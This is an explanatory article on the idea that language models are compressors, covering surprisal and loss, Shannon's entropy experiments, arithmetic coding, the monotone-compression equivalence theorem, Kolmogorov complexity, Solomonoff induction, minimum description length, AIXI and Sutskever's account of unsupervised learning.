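# Language models as lossy compressors of their training data and the world

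## What "compression" means here

Large language models, the neural networks behind assistants such as ChatGPT, Claude and Gemini, learn mainly by predicting text one small piece at a time. Data compression means encoding information in fewer bits. Prediction and compression share their mathematics, because a program that predicts a text well can also store that text in little space. Because of this link, people have described a language model as a compressor, as a compressed copy of the web, and as a system whose intelligence comes from compression. These are different claims, and evidence for one is often not evidence for another.

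### Tokens, weights and training

A language model takes in text and returns a probability for each token that might come next. Tokens are words or pieces of words. Most English tokens are whole words, often with the space in front attached. Text in other languages breaks into smaller pieces. In the widely used textbook *Speech and Language Processing*, for example, Jurafsky and Martin (2026) count 27 tokens in a German title of twelve words.

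Given the phrase "So long and thanks for", a model might assign "all" a probability of 0.44 as the next token, "the" 0.33, "your" 0.15 and "that" 0.08. To produce text, a program picks one token at random in proportion to these probabilities, adds it to the phrase, and runs the model again on the longer phrase. If it picks "all", the model then assigns "the" a probability of 0.77. A chatbot writes its answer by repeating this process.

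A language model turns input text into probabilities through a long calculation that uses a fixed set of numbers, called weights or parameters. Meta's Llama 3.1 405B has 405 billion of them, and models range from under a billion to many trillions. A new model's weights are random, and its predictions are useless until pretraining. During pretraining, a program feeds in a passage, compares the model's probabilities with the tokens that really came next, and adjusts the weights slightly to make those tokens more probable. It does this over trillions of tokens. Nobody enters grammar or facts by hand. If the text contains "The author of 'A Room of One's Own' is Virginia Woolf", the program adjusts the weights to make "Virginia" more likely at that point, because that improves the prediction.

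After pretraining, developers keep the weights and set the training text aside. The result is a base model, which continues whatever text it receives. Most people only use models that have also gone through post-training, which is further training on instructions paired with good responses, on human preferences between answers, and on tasks such as reasoning problems. In *Pre-training is (still) not plateauing*, Raschka (2026) says that pretraining supplies knowledge and post-training gives the model access to it. Both stages change the weights. Jurafsky and Martin point out that a user's prompt does not change them; it changes only the text the model is working from.

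Pretraining adjusts the weights only to predict text, and this objective has an exact counterpart in compression. Post-training also has other objectives, such as producing answers that people prefer. Claims about "the model" as a compressor therefore apply primarily to the base model, and they need further argument before they apply to the assistant built from it.

### Measuring a prediction in bits

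The link to compression becomes visible once predictions have a cost in bits. The cost of a token is its surprisal, equal to −log₂ *p*, where *p* is the probability that the model gave it. A token with probability 1/2 costs one bit, one with probability 1/4 costs two, and a token that the model treated as certain costs nothing. For the phrase above the costs are:

| Token after "So long and thanks for" | Probability | Surprisal (bits) |
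|---|---|---|
| all | 0.44 | 1.18 |
| the | 0.33 | 1.60 |
| your | 0.15 | 2.74 |
| that | 0.08 | 3.64 |

We take the logarithm so that multiplying probabilities along a text corresponds to adding bits. The chance of "all" and then "the" is 0.44 × 0.77, or about 0.34. Encoding the pair takes 1.18 + 0.38, or 1.56 bits, which is −log₂ of 0.34.

Surprisal also depends on what a model has learned. "So long, and thanks for all the" is a Douglas Adams book title missing its last word, "fish". A model that has learned the title might give "fish" a probability of 0.9, which is a surprisal of 0.15 bits. A model that has learned only general patterns of English might give it a probability of 0.001, which is a surprisal of about ten bits.

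Loss, also called cross-entropy or log-perplexity, is the average surprisal per token. Over "all the" it is 1.56 divided by 2, or 0.78 bits. Researchers usually use natural logarithms instead, which gives 0.54 nats. Pretraining reduces this quantity. Perplexity undoes the logarithm, so here it is 2 to the power 0.78 (or *e* to the power 0.54), about 1.7. It is in effect the number of equally likely options the model is choosing among, so a perplexity of 1.7 means that these tokens were, on average, easier to predict than a coin toss.

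Loss per token is hard to compare across models because two models may split the same sentence into different numbers of tokens, and the one with longer tokens makes fewer but harder predictions. Dividing the total surprisal by the number of characters removes this problem. " all the" has eight characters, including spaces, so its surprisal is about 0.2 bits per character. Some researchers divide by bytes instead, which gives nearly the same result for plain English because an unaccented letter takes up one byte, or 8 bits, in an ordinary text file.

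Real text is much less predictable than a stock phrase. In *Compression and Intelligence*, Greene (2026) measured 0.60 bits per byte for Qwen3-14B, an open model with 14 billion weights, on a sample of 2026 news articles.

### Lossless and lossy

A ZIP file is a familiar example of lossless compression, because unzipping it restores every letter of the original. When a run of characters has already occurred in the last 32 kilobytes of text, the usual ZIP method, which gzip also uses, writes a short pointer to the earlier occurrence instead of the characters. This saves a lot of space on English prose or computer code but none on random characters, which have no repeats to exploit. No lossless method can shrink every file, because there are fewer short files than long ones. If all the long files shrank, at least two would become the same short file, and nobody could tell which one to restore.

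A JPEG is lossy. It permanently discards some of a photograph's detail, so the picture it produces resembles the original but doesn't match it pixel for pixel. In return, the file can be far smaller than any lossless method would allow. The choice of what to discard depends on a judgement about what matters. JPEG drops slight variations of colour that the eye hardly registers, and MP3 drops sounds that most people can't hear. *Learning Is Forgetting* (Conklin, Hosking and colleagues, 2026) draws a parallel between this kind of compression and language models. We learn little from hearing that something is lossy compression until we know what the scheme preserves and how far the reconstruction may differ from the original.

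### Three claims

**A language model can compress any text losslessly.** If a sender and a receiver have the same model, the sender can run it over a text and, at each token, send just enough bits to identify the token that occurred. The more probable the token is under the model, the fewer bits this takes. The receiver runs the same model, gets the same probabilities, and uses the bits to recover each token in turn. A technique called arithmetic coding brings the message's length to within a couple of bits of the text's total surprisal. *Compression Represents Intelligence Linearly* (2024) therefore concludes that a model with a lower loss on some text will also compress that text into fewer bits. *Perplexity and Intelligence* (Pachocki, 2026) describes OpenAI's pretraining as "training a compressor", and lossless compression is the sense of that phrase that the mathematics supports.

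The claim requires only that the model give every possible token a probability above zero and that the two parties compute exactly the same probabilities. Any text can then be recovered exactly, but only text that the model predicts better than chance gets shorter. In *Language Modeling Is Compression*, Delétang, Ruoss and colleagues (2023) fed random data to Llama 2, a model trained on text, and the output was 3% larger than the input.

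The receiver also needs the model, which can be far bigger than the message. Greene's news sample was 1 megabyte, while the weights of the smallest model in that comparison take up 600 megabytes, even at one byte per weight. Someone trying to save disk space has to count the weights, but they can be left out when measuring how well the model predicts.

**The weights are a lossy compressed version of the training data.** In this second claim, the weights are the compressed file, and the original is the text that the developers trained on. The best-known version of this idea is the writer Ted Chiang's comparison of ChatGPT to a blurry JPEG of the web. In the lossless scheme, by contrast, the weights are part of the unzipping program, and the message can be a text that was never in the training data. Greene chose news published a year after the release of the Qwen3 weights so that the weights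 wouldn't already contain it.

A language model's weights are not a lossless copy of its training data. Llama 3.1 405B trained on more than 15 trillion tokens, or about 37 per weight. At the usual 16 bits per weight, that leaves less than half a bit of storage per token. Qwen3-14B needed 0.60 bits per byte to compress a sample of news, which is roughly 2.4 bits per token, since an English token is about four bytes. The comparison is rough because web text is more repetitive than a news sample, but the gap is wide enough that Llama's weights can't hold most of the exact wording of its training text.

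That rules out a perfect copy but doesn't show that the weights contain an approximate one. For the weights to be a lossy version of the training data in the way a JPEG is a lossy version of a photograph, there would have to be a way to recover approximate versions of the documents, and a measure of error by which they count as close. This would also have to work across the training data as a whole. A model that can reproduce a famous speech has stored that speech, but it may have kept nothing recognisable of the average web page.

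On a weaker reading, training is lossy compression simply because it discards information and keeps what helps prediction. Conklin and colleagues defend a version of this reading and explicitly distinguish it from using a model as a lossless compressor. They fed 10,000 samples of web text to OLMo2 7B, an open model, at successive points in its pretraining, and estimated how much information its internal states carried about the input tokens and about the tokens to come. The states first gained information, then lost some of what they held about the input, approaching the point where they kept only what was relevant to the prediction. This is evidence about how a model processes its input, but it doesn't measure how much of any training document someone could recover from the weights. The weaker reading also applies to many things besides language models. A straight line fitted to a thousand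 measurements discards most of the data and keeps what helps prediction, yet few people would call it a blurry copy of the measurements.

**Compressing text well requires capturing the processes in the world that produced it.** Ilya Sutskever, then chief scientist of OpenAI, argued in a 2023 interview with Dwarkesh Patel that predicting the next token well requires understanding "the underlying reality that led to the creation of that token". The statistics of text come from the thoughts, feelings and ideas of the people who wrote it, he reasoned, so a system can't compress those statistics properly without working out what produces them.

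A program can compress text without any knowledge of the world. The gzip program reduced Greene's news articles from 8 bits per byte to about 3 by finding repeated strings. It can even be used to generate text. Barry (2026), in *Can gzip be a language model?*, gave it Shakespeare and searched for the continuations that it compressed best. The results had speakers' names in capitals and scraps of Elizabethan phrasing, but they made no sense. So the claim that compressing text well requires knowledge of the world has to be about lower bit rates, where further savings must come from something other than repeated strings and common word patterns.

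Arithmetic shows how this might happen. "The square root of 4 is 2" is common enough that a model can predict the last token by having stored the sentence. "The square root of 7,569 is 87" is rare, and there are endless sentences like it. Storing them individually would take a great many weights, and each would reduce the loss only slightly, whereas a procedure for taking square roots would cover them all. For the claim to be true in general, text must be full of cases like this one, shortcuts that use fewer weights must not work as well, and training must find the procedure, which the mathematics of compression doesn't guarantee. The claim also needs a test of "capturing" other than low loss, such as correct answers in situations unlike any in the training text, or it is true by definition.

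Text is produced directly by people, who make mistakes and have habits. A model trained on enough sentences like "The professor said that he", an example from Jurafsky and Martin, may come to associate professors with men. That association can accurately predict what people write, but it is a bad belief about professors. A system that perfectly captured the process behind its training text would reproduce common errors as often as people make them.

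In practice, one of the three claims can be true while another is false. gzip compresses text losslessly but has no training data to be a copy of. A model might store blurred versions of millions of documents without having learned any procedures, or it might have learned good procedures while keeping almost none of the text it learned them from.

However, people mostly want the idea of compression to explain how models behave: why a model states a falsehood as fact (a hallucination), how it solves a problem that nobody had written down, and why it fails at one that looks easier. It is not obvious that lossless coding can explain any of this, because it works with any model that assigns probabilities, whether or not the model's answers are true. The view of the weights as a lossy copy seems to offer an explanation of hallucination, in which the model replaces lost detail with plausible filler,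 and the claim about underlying processes seems to offer one of reasoning. It remains unclear whether any of these three ideas explains how models behave, or whether each only describes, in terms of bits, that developers trained them to predict text.

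## The proof that prediction and compression are equivalent

Most of the proof that a language model can compress any text losslessly is older than language models. Claude Shannon, in *A Mathematical Theory of Communication* (1948), worked out how few bits a message needs when the probabilities of its symbols are known. In the 1970s engineers found a practical way to get within a bit or two of that limit. The reverse claim, that every compressor is also a predictor, was not stated exactly until October 2026, and it holds only under a condition.

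### Shannon's limit

Shannon modeled a source of text as a random process that picks one symbol after another, with probabilities that may depend on the earlier symbols. One of his examples is a source that emits the letters A, B, C and D with probabilities 1/2, 1/4, 1/8 and 1/8, each letter independent of the last. The obvious code uses two bits per letter. Shannon's code represents A as 0, B as 10, C as 110 and D as 111. Half the letters take one bit, a quarter take two and a quarter take three, which averages 1.75 bits per letter. The code is "prefix-free", meaning that no codeword is the beginning of another, so the message needs no separators.

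The figure of 1.75 is also the average surprisal of the source's letters under their true probabilities, which is the source's entropy, *H*. By the source coding theorem, no lossless code can use fewer than *H* bits per symbol on average, but codes can get arbitrarily close to *H* by encoding symbols in long enough blocks.

There are 2²⁰⁰⁰ possible strings of 1,000 letters from this source, but almost all the probability falls on roughly 2¹⁷⁵⁰ of them, in which about half the letters are A, a quarter are B, and so on. Numbering those strings takes about 1,750 bits. With many fewer bits, some strings would have to share a number.

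Shannon generated some English by hand to show that it could be treated as such a source. He opened a book at random, copied a word, turned to another page, read on until that word came up, copied the word after it, and repeated the procedure. Part of the result reads "attack on an English writer that the character of this". Samples built from single letters or pairs of letters looked much less like English. Shannon set meaning aside as "irrelevant to the engineering problem", and the theorem doesn't depend on it.

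### Guessing the next letter

Calculating entropy requires the source's probabilities, which are known for a four-letter toy source but not for English. In *Prediction and Entropy of Printed English* (1951), Shannon used a person in place of a table of probabilities, reasoning that anyone who speaks a language has enormous implicit knowledge of its statistics. The subject guessed an unfamiliar passage one character at a time and learned the right answer after each guess. In one 129-character passage, the subject guessed 89 characters correctly.

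In a second version, the subject kept guessing each character until the guess was right, and Shannon wrote down the number of guesses, turning the passage into a list of numbers. Of 102 characters, 79 took one guess, 8 took two, and 8 took more than five.

That list contains all the information in the original passage. Shannon imagined an identical twin of the subject, who would make the same guesses in the same order. Someone with only the list could recover the passage by having the twin guess each character until reaching the guess the list indicates, then writing that character down. This is the same scheme as when a sender and a receiver both run a language model, with the subject and the twin in place of the two copies.

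Shannon derived an upper and a lower bound on the entropy of the text from the guess counts. The upper bound is the entropy of the guess counts. The lower bound is the entropy the same counts would imply if, at every point in the text, some set of characters were equally likely and all others impossible. For a subject who could see the previous 100 characters, the bounds were 1.3 and 0.6 bits per character, compared with about 4.75 bits if the 26 letters and the space were all equally likely.

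The bounds are far apart because guesses show how a subject ranks the letters, but not how probable the subject thinks each one is. A subject who guesses E first might think E almost certain or only slightly more likely than A. *Express Your Doubts* (2025) distinguishes the game, which requires a best guess, from language modeling, which requires an estimate of each probability. *Refining the Estimated Entropy of English by Shannon Game Simulation* cites a statistical model from 1996 that reached 1.22 bits per character. Because this figure is inside Shannon's range, it was unclear whether the model predicted text as well as people do.

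Cover and King (1978), in *A convergent gambling estimate of the entropy of English*, replaced the guesses with bets. Their subject divided a stake among the 27 characters, and the bet on the right one paid 27 for 1. A subject who put half the money on the right character would multiply the stake by 13.5, and one who spread the money evenly would break even. The growth of the stake therefore shows the probability the subject gave the right character, and so its surprisal. A language model similarly divides probability among the possible tokens at each position.

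### Arithmetic coding

Shannon's four-letter code reaches the limit exactly, because every probability in it is a power of one half, which makes every surprisal a whole number of bits. Language models rarely give such probabilities. A token with probability 0.9 has a surprisal of 0.15 bits, but its own codeword would take at least one bit. Encoding long blocks of tokens together solves this in principle, but a table of codewords for all possible blocks would be too large to build.

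Arithmetic coding, which Delétang and colleagues credit to Rissanen (1976) and Pasco (1977), gives the whole text a single codeword and works it out one symbol at a time. It starts with the interval from 0 to 1 and divides it among the possible first symbols in proportion to their probabilities. It keeps the part that belongs to the symbol that occurred, divides that part among the possible second symbols, and continues to the end of the text. For the string ABC from Shannon's source, the steps are:

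| Symbol | Its share of the current interval | Interval afterwards | Width |
|---|---|---|---|
| (start) | | 0 to 1 | 1 |
| A | from 0 to 1/2 of the way along | 0 to 0.5 | 1/2 |
| B | from 1/2 to 3/4 of the way along | 0.25 to 0.375 | 1/8 |
| C | from 3/4 to 7/8 of the way along | 0.34375 to 0.359375 | 1/64 |

The final width is 1/2 × 1/4 × 1/8, or 1/64, which is the probability of the whole string. Any number in the final interval identifies ABC, so the sender only has to transmit enough binary digits to specify one. In binary, 0.34375 is 0.010110, and every number that begins with those six digits lies in the interval, so the code is 010110. Its length, six bits, equals −log₂(1/64), the sum of the three surprisals (1 + 2 + 3). Writing Shannon's codewords 0, 10 and 110 in a row gives the same six bits.

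The receiver reverses the steps. The number 0.34375 is in the lower half of the interval from 0 to 1, so the first letter is A. It is in B's part of A's interval, and in C's part of that smaller interval, so the next two letters are B and C. The receiver stops at a special end symbol or after an agreed number of letters.

Usually the final interval doesn't line up so neatly with binary fractions. Delétang and colleagues encode the string AIXI with a made-up model and get an interval from 0.322 to 0.341. Its width corresponds to about 5.7 bits, but the shortest binary string that stays inside it, 0101010, has seven. In general the code needs at most two bits more than the surprisal. Rounding up to a whole number of bits adds up to one, and the other is needed because the interval may straddle a boundary between binary fractions. This overhead occurs once per text, so even a million-token document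 needs at most two extra bits.

The probabilities can change from one symbol to the next, so a language model can supply them. Before each token, the program runs the model on the text so far and divides the current interval according to the probabilities the model returns.

### The cost of a wrong model

Apart from those two bits, the length of the code is the loss multiplied by the number of tokens. Pretraining on a text is therefore the same optimization as searching for weights that would give that text a shorter code.

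The model's probabilities will differ from those of the source, and the difference has an exact price. Suppose Shannon's four-letter source produces the text, and three people encode it with different models:

| Model's probabilities for A, B, C, D | Average cost (bits per letter) | Excess over entropy |
|---|---|---|
| 1/2, 1/4, 1/8, 1/8 | 1.75 | 0 |
| 1/4, 1/4, 1/4, 1/4 | 2 | 0.25 |
| 1/8, 1/8, 1/4, 1/2 | 2.625 | 0.875 |

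The last column is the Kullback-Leibler divergence. If *p* is the true probability of each symbol and *q* the model's, the divergence is the sum of *p* log₂(*p*/*q*) over all symbols. It is zero when *q* matches *p* for every symbol and positive otherwise. The third model gives its highest probability to a rare letter and does worse than no compression. A model that gave zero probability to a symbol that then occurred would need infinitely many bits to encode it.

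So the expected loss is the entropy of the source plus the divergence. Training can reduce only the divergence, since the entropy doesn't depend on the model. With real text, we observe only the sum. A loss of 0.6 bits per character could come from a nearly perfect model of fairly unpredictable text, or from a mediocre model of much more predictable text. Distinguishing the two requires an estimate of the text's entropy, which is one reason Shannon's question about the entropy of English still matters.

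The result also depends on which text the average covers. A model that has memorized its training documents will give them very short codes, but its codes for other documents may still be long.

### Turning gzip into a text generator

A compressor can also be used as a predictor. Arithmetic coding compresses a text with probability 1/64 to about six bits, so if another compressor shrinks a text to six bits, we can treat it as having assigned that text a probability of 1/64. To predict the next byte, Delétang and colleagues compress the text so far, then compress it again with each possible next byte attached. Each bit that a byte adds to the output halves its weight. A program can then generate text from these weights as it would from a language model's probabilities.

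"Language Modeling Is Compression" used gzip to generate 100-byte continuations of a 1,948-byte passage from a Wikipedia article about the House of Lords. One continuation includes the string "thformp0iufoof Lo e7vkoasaeka". Given the same passage, DeepMind's language model Chinchilla 70B wrote that a peer with two titles "may choose which title to use".

One problem is that gzip's output is a whole number of bytes. Barry found that adding one character often leaves the compressed length unchanged, so many candidates tie. Another is that looking one byte ahead doesn't show whether that byte starts a long repeated string, which gzip would encode compactly. Barry's program therefore compares longer continuations. It keeps a set of the most compressible partial continuations, extends each by every byte in the corpus, discards all but the best, and chooses a continuation only after a fixed number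 of bytes. With Shakespeare as the corpus, this produced lines like "Pray now, nocamest thou to a morsel".

Barry also had to hide most of the program's earlier output from gzip. Otherwise the program fell into a loop, because the most compressible continuation was often a copy of what it had just written. The text that compresses best is the most probable text, which may be very different from a typical sample.

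### Compressors that preserve order

Language models compress text well, but compressors have performed poorly when converted into language models. In *Language Modeling is Monotone Compression*, Mazor, Morgan and Pass (2026) asked whether this reflects a flaw in the conversion or a deeper problem. They found that the conversion works in both directions if the compressor is monotone, meaning that if one text comes before another in alphabetical order, its codeword does too. Shannon's four-letter code is monotone because the codewords for A, B, C and D are 0, 10, 110 and 111, which are in order. Arithmetic coding is also monotone because it lays out the intervals in alphabetical order.

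The theorem covers predictors and compressors whose running time grows no faster than some fixed power of the text's length. If a predictor's expected total loss on a text is within δ bits of the entropy, one can build an order-preserving compressor whose expected code length is within δ + 2 bits of it. Conversely, if an order-preserving compressor's expected code length is within δ bits of the entropy, one can build a predictor whose expected total loss is also within δ bits. The extra two bits come from arithmetic coding and are added only once per text.

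The first half of the proof repeats the arithmetic coding argument. The second half starts by decoding random bits. If someone tosses a coin repeatedly and decodes the results with Shannon's four-letter code, A comes out half the time, B a quarter, and C and D an eighth each. In general, a text with a codeword of *L* bits comes out with probability at least 2⁻ᴸ, so its surprisal is at most *L* bits.

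This defines a probability for every complete text, but a predictor needs the probability of the next token. The probability that "and" follows "So long" is the fraction of random bit strings that decode to texts beginning "So long and", divided by the fraction that decode to texts beginning "So long". If the bit strings are 100 bits long, there are 2¹⁰⁰ of them, far too many to check. With an order-preserving compressor, though, the strings that decode to texts with a given beginning form one unbroken block. A program can find each end of the block by binary search in about 100 steps, and the distance between the ends gives the fraction.

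This method works with whole texts, so it also avoids an error that builds up in the recipe of Delétang and colleagues. Suppose every token is 0 with probability 0.6 or 1 with probability 0.4. Code lengths are whole numbers of bits, so the ratio of the two probabilities in their recipe must be a power of two. The closest it can get is 2/3 and 1/3, which adds 0.014 bits per token, or about 14,000 bits over a million tokens.

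Mazor and colleagues then showed that the condition on order is necessary if one-way functions exist. These are functions that are easy to compute but that no efficient program can reliably invert. Modern cryptography assumes that they exist, although a proof would also settle the famous question of whether P equals NP, by showing that it doesn't. (Strictly, the theorem uses a slightly weaker kind, which only has to be hard to invert at infinitely many input lengths.)

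The counterexample uses a pseudorandom generator, a program that stretches a short random seed into a longer string that no efficient test can tell from coin tosses. Such generators exist if one-way functions do. The generator stretches a random 1,000-bit seed to 2,000 bits, and the text is those 2,000 bits followed by the seed. A compressor can keep only the seed, because the receiver can run the generator again, so the compressed text takes 1,000 bits, which is exactly the entropy. A predictor has to start with the pseudorandom part, where it can do no better than guess and so needs about one bit for each bit of text. It therefore needs roughly 2,000 bits or more in total, and the excess over the entropy grows in proportion to the length of the seed.

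The compressor in this example scrambles the order of the texts, so binary search is useless. Computing the probability of the next bit would require finding which seeds produce the bits so far, which the generator makes infeasible.

The same text would be easy to predict if the seed came first. The seed would take 1,000 bits and the rest would take none, because a program could compute it from the seed. Shannon noted that the entropy of a language is the same forwards and backwards, and his subject guessed nearly as well backwards, with 66 correct first guesses against 70 forwards. But entropy doesn't account for how much computation a prediction takes, and when computation is limited, the direction of reading can matter a great deal.

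If one-way functions of this kind don't exist, the condition on order is unnecessary. Mazor and colleagues proved that any efficient compressor could then be turned into an efficient predictor that is almost as good, with a small error in its probabilities.

Barry repeats the slogan that every compressor is a predictor. This is true in the sense that every prefix-free compressor implies a probability for each text, and so for each next token. But the slogan is probably false if predicting means calculating those probabilities efficiently, because no general method can do that if the assumptions behind cryptography are correct, even for compressors that reach the entropy exactly.

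Mazor and colleagues suggest that this explains why compressors have made such poor text generators. For gzip, it is probably only part of the explanation. The theorem rules out a conversion that works for every compressor, and its counterexample is a text built for the purpose. Ordinary prose contains little like it, with rare exceptions such as a web page that prints a cryptographic hash and then the password that produced it. Gzip also compresses English much less than a language model does, so even a perfect conversion would yield a much weaker predictor than a language model.

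### What the proof leaves open

The equivalence holds for bad predictors as well as good ones. A model with random weights that spreads its probability evenly over 100,000 tokens has a loss of about 17 bits per token, and arithmetic coding turns it into a compressor that uses about the same number. The proof gives no reason to expect that training will find a better model, or that a better model will be useful for anything other than compression. The objection that compression merely restates the training objective arises because the equivalence holds for any predictor.

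The proof doesn't require the text to be true, and a perfect model of what people write would repeat their mistakes. The proof also doesn't depend on how a model arrives at its probabilities. Two models that assign the same probabilities produce the same codes, even if one looks the answers up and the other works them out. Shannon used the digits of π as an example of a source with zero entropy, because a machine at the receiving end can calculate the digits without being sent a message. A system that treated them as random would need about 3.3 bits per digit. If one model has stored the first thousand digits and another has learned a procedure for calculating them, their losses and code lengths on those digits can be identical, and only later digits would reveal the difference.

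## Theories that link compression to intelligence

Theorists who link compression to intelligence count the bits of the program along with the bits of the data, and they argue that shorter programs make better predictions about unseen data. For example, a table of the digits of π and a program that calculates them may give the same loss, but they differ in length. A table of a thousand digits takes about 3,300 bits and grows with every digit added, while the program stays almost the same length however many digits it prints.

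### The shortest program

The Kolmogorov complexity of a string *x*, written *K*(*x*), is the length in bits of the shortest program that outputs *x* and then halts. Shannon entropy is defined for a probability distribution, whereas *K* is defined for a single string. The first million digits of π have low complexity because a short program can generate them, but most strings have no short program. *From Entropy to Epiplexity* (Finzi, Qiu and colleagues, 2026) reviews a counting argument which shows that fewer than one string in a thousand has a program even ten bits shorter than the string itself.

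The choice of programming language changes the length of a string's shortest program by at most a fixed amount. An interpreter written in one language can run programs written in another, and the interpreter's length doesn't depend on the string.

No program can compute *K* for every string. Finding the shortest program would mean running all the shorter candidates, but some never halt, and no general method can identify which. A short program that outputs a string proves that the string is simple. But Gregory Chaitin showed that every formal system has a limit above which it cannot prove a particular string's complexity to be. Finzi and colleagues estimate that this limit is often no more than a few thousand bits, far below the terabytes in a large AI model.

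### Solomonoff's predictor

In the early 1960s, Ray Solomonoff devised a method of prediction based on program length. According to *Raymond J. Solomonoff 1926-2009*, he introduced what we now call Kolmogorov complexity as an auxiliary concept. The method gives every program a starting weight of 2⁻ᴸ, where *L* is its length in bits. This is the chance of writing that program by tossing a coin for each bit. The method then discards programs that contradict the data and combines the predictions of the rest according to their weights.

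Suppose the data are 0101010101 and only two programs remain. One is 20 bits long and repeats 01 forever, so it predicts 0 next. The other is 30 bits long and prints 01 five times, then only 1s. The first program is 10 bits shorter, so it has 2¹⁰ times the weight, and the odds in favour of 0 are 1,024 to 1. The method also works with programs that output probabilities. These programs lose weight gradually when they predict badly.

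Solomonoff's convergence theorem, published in 1978, covers data from any process that a computer could simulate, including processes that involve chance. It limits the predictor's total error, defined as the sum, over all steps and possible symbols, of the squared difference between the predicted and true probabilities. Over an infinitely long sequence, the expected total is at most 0.69 times *K*(*μ*), where *μ* is the true process and *K*(*μ*) is the length of its shortest program in bits. Predicting a fair coin toss with probabilities of 0.6 and 0.4 adds 0.02 to the total. If the process has a 1,000-bit program, the predictor can therefore make errors of that size only about 35,000 times on average, however long the sequence.

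The proof uses compression. The true process is one of the candidates, with a weight of at least 2 to the power −*K*(*μ*), so the weighted mixture gives any text at least that fraction of its true probability. A code based on the mixture is then at most *K*(*μ*) bits longer than a code based on the true process. Because this limit stays the same however long the text gets, the mixture's predictions must approach the true probabilities. Arbital's *Solomonoff induction* applies the same reasoning to people. If a program could simulate you, the mixture includes a copy of you with a very low weight, so you can't outperform the mixture by more than a fixed number of bits.

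The guarantee needs the whole mixture rather than the shortest program alone. Hutter (2005), in *Sequential Predictions based on Algorithmic Complexity*, studied a predictor that uses only the shortest program. It converges if the data follow a fixed rule, but in general it doesn't if they involve chance. No computer can calculate the whole mixture, and the guarantee may also be weak in practice, because the process that produces the text of the web could have an enormous *K*(*μ*).

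### Minimum description length

Jorma Rissanen turned Solomonoff's idea into a usable statistical method by replacing the set of all programs with a chosen family of models. Under his minimum description length principle, one chooses the model that minimizes the number of bits needed to describe the model plus the number needed to describe the data using that model.

A two-part code sends these separately. For 1,000 coin tosses with 700 heads, three candidate models cost:

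| Model | Bits for the model | Bits for the data | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| A fair coin | 0 | 1,000 | 1,000 |
| A coin that lands heads 70% of the time | 10 | 881 | 891 |
| A list of all the tosses | 1,000 | 0 | 1,000 |

Ten bits are enough to state the number of heads in 1,000 coin flips. A list of every flip fits the data perfectly but is no shorter than the data, so a method that favors the shortest total description penalizes memorization without needing a separate test set.

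For a neural network, a two-part code has to include the weights, and it is hard to decide how precisely to encode each one. The other form of the method, the prequential code, avoids this problem by training the network as the data is sent. Yang, Shi and colleagues (2026), in *Does Compression Imply Generalization?*, explain it with a sender, Alice, and a receiver, Bob, who start with the same untrained network and the same training procedure. Alice encodes the first batch of data with the untrained network. Both then train on that batch, Alice encodes the next batch with the improved network, and so on. By the end, Bob has the data and can reproduce the trained network without Alice sending any weights.

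For the coin, Alice and Bob could start at even odds and estimate the chance of heads from the tosses so far, adding one imaginary head and one imaginary tail. The whole sequence then takes about 886 bits, 5 more than if they had known the 70% figure from the start. This excess, called the regret, is in effect the number of bits needed to learn the model.

This part of the theory applies to real networks almost unchanged. If every batch in pretraining is new, the loss on each batch just before the update is the length of its code, so the area under the loss curve is the length of a complete code for the training data. The part of that area above the final loss is the regret, a rough estimate of how much information the weights have absorbed. The estimate is rough because the whole message encodes data, with no bits set aside for the weights.

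### From prediction to action

Marcus Hutter, a computer scientist who funds a prize for compressing Wikipedia, extends the argument to intelligence in general, which he informally defines as an agent's ability to achieve goals in a wide range of environments. He argues in the Human Knowledge Compression Contest's *Frequently Asked Questions & Answers* that better compression leads to better prediction, and that predicting the environment well is key to acting well.

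Hutter's ideal agent, AIXI, receives an observation and a numerical reward after each action. It considers every program that would have produced its past observations and rewards, given its past actions, and weights each by 2⁻ᴸ, where L is the program's length in bits, as Solomonoff did. It then takes the action with the highest expected total future reward. In *One Decade of Universal Artificial Intelligence* (2012), Hutter calls AIXI "more a theory or formal definition rather than an algorithm". A real computer could produce successive approximations to AIXI's choices but couldn't in general determine when they had become correct.

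Compression supplies only the predictions in this design, not the rewards or the planning, and pretraining on text includes neither of those. Compression also counts all bits equally. A choice between two synonyms can take as many bits to encode as the word "not" in a safety instruction, but the "not" matters far more to someone acting on the text. A model could therefore reduce its loss a good deal without becoming much better at making decisions.

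### Joint compression and unsupervised learning

In a 2023 talk, transcribed in *On Ilya Sutskever's A Theory of Unsupervised Learning*, Sutskever used Kolmogorov complexity to address why unsupervised learning, such as predicting raw text, works. In supervised learning, a model trains on labelled examples. If it makes few errors on them and has few adjustable parameters compared with the number of examples, it is guaranteed to make few errors on new examples from the same source. Unsupervised learning had no such guarantee, and Sutskever found it puzzling that optimizing one objective improves results on a different one that developers care about.

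Sutskever imagines compressing two datasets together. For example, *X* might be a large collection of English text and *Y* a thousand film reviews, labelled positive or negative in equal numbers. A compressor that has learned no English needs about 1,000 bits to store the labels. A good compressor will have learned from *X* which words people use to complain. If it can predict nine labels in ten, and its probabilities match that accuracy, it needs only about 470 bits. Sutskever calls the saving from joint compression the structure that *X* and *Y* share.

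The ideal compressor finds all such structure. The shortest program that outputs a dataset can't be much longer than the file any other compressor produces plus that compressor's code, because a program could contain both. A learner that matched this ideal would have low regret, meaning that no other learner could have gotten much more help from *X*. Low regret doesn't guarantee that *X* helps, since even the best possible learner gets nothing from *X* if it is random noise.

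As evidence, Sutskever cited OpenAI's 2020 work on predicting images one pixel at a time. The better the networks predicted pixels, the better a simple classifier could recognize objects from their internal states. He conceded that one can explain the behaviour of GPT models without mentioning compression, by saying that they learn which text tends to follow which. The theory also doesn't explain why simple classifiers work so well on the networks' internal states.

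### Gradient descent as a search for programs

Sutskever applied the theory to neural networks by comparing them to small computers. In this comparison, gradient descent, the procedure that adjusts a network's weights, is a search over the programs the computer can run. Larger networks would then come closer to the ideal compressor.

Gradient descent is only loosely comparable to a search for the shortest program. It looks for weights that lower the loss, and ordinary pretraining doesn't penalize weights for having a long description. Sutskever noted that a full accounting would include the description length of the parameters. Gradient descent also moves in small steps, each chosen to improve the current predictions, so it may never reach a short program that is useless until all its parts are in place. In an extreme case, if one-way functions exist, the output of a pseudorandom generator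 has a short description that no efficient procedure, including training a network, can find.

A prequential code partly repairs the argument, because a network that learns quickly yields a short code even if its weights look complicated. Developers do select for fast learning when they compare architectures and training methods. This gives a reason to expect efficient learners, but it doesn't show that they have found anything like the shortest program.

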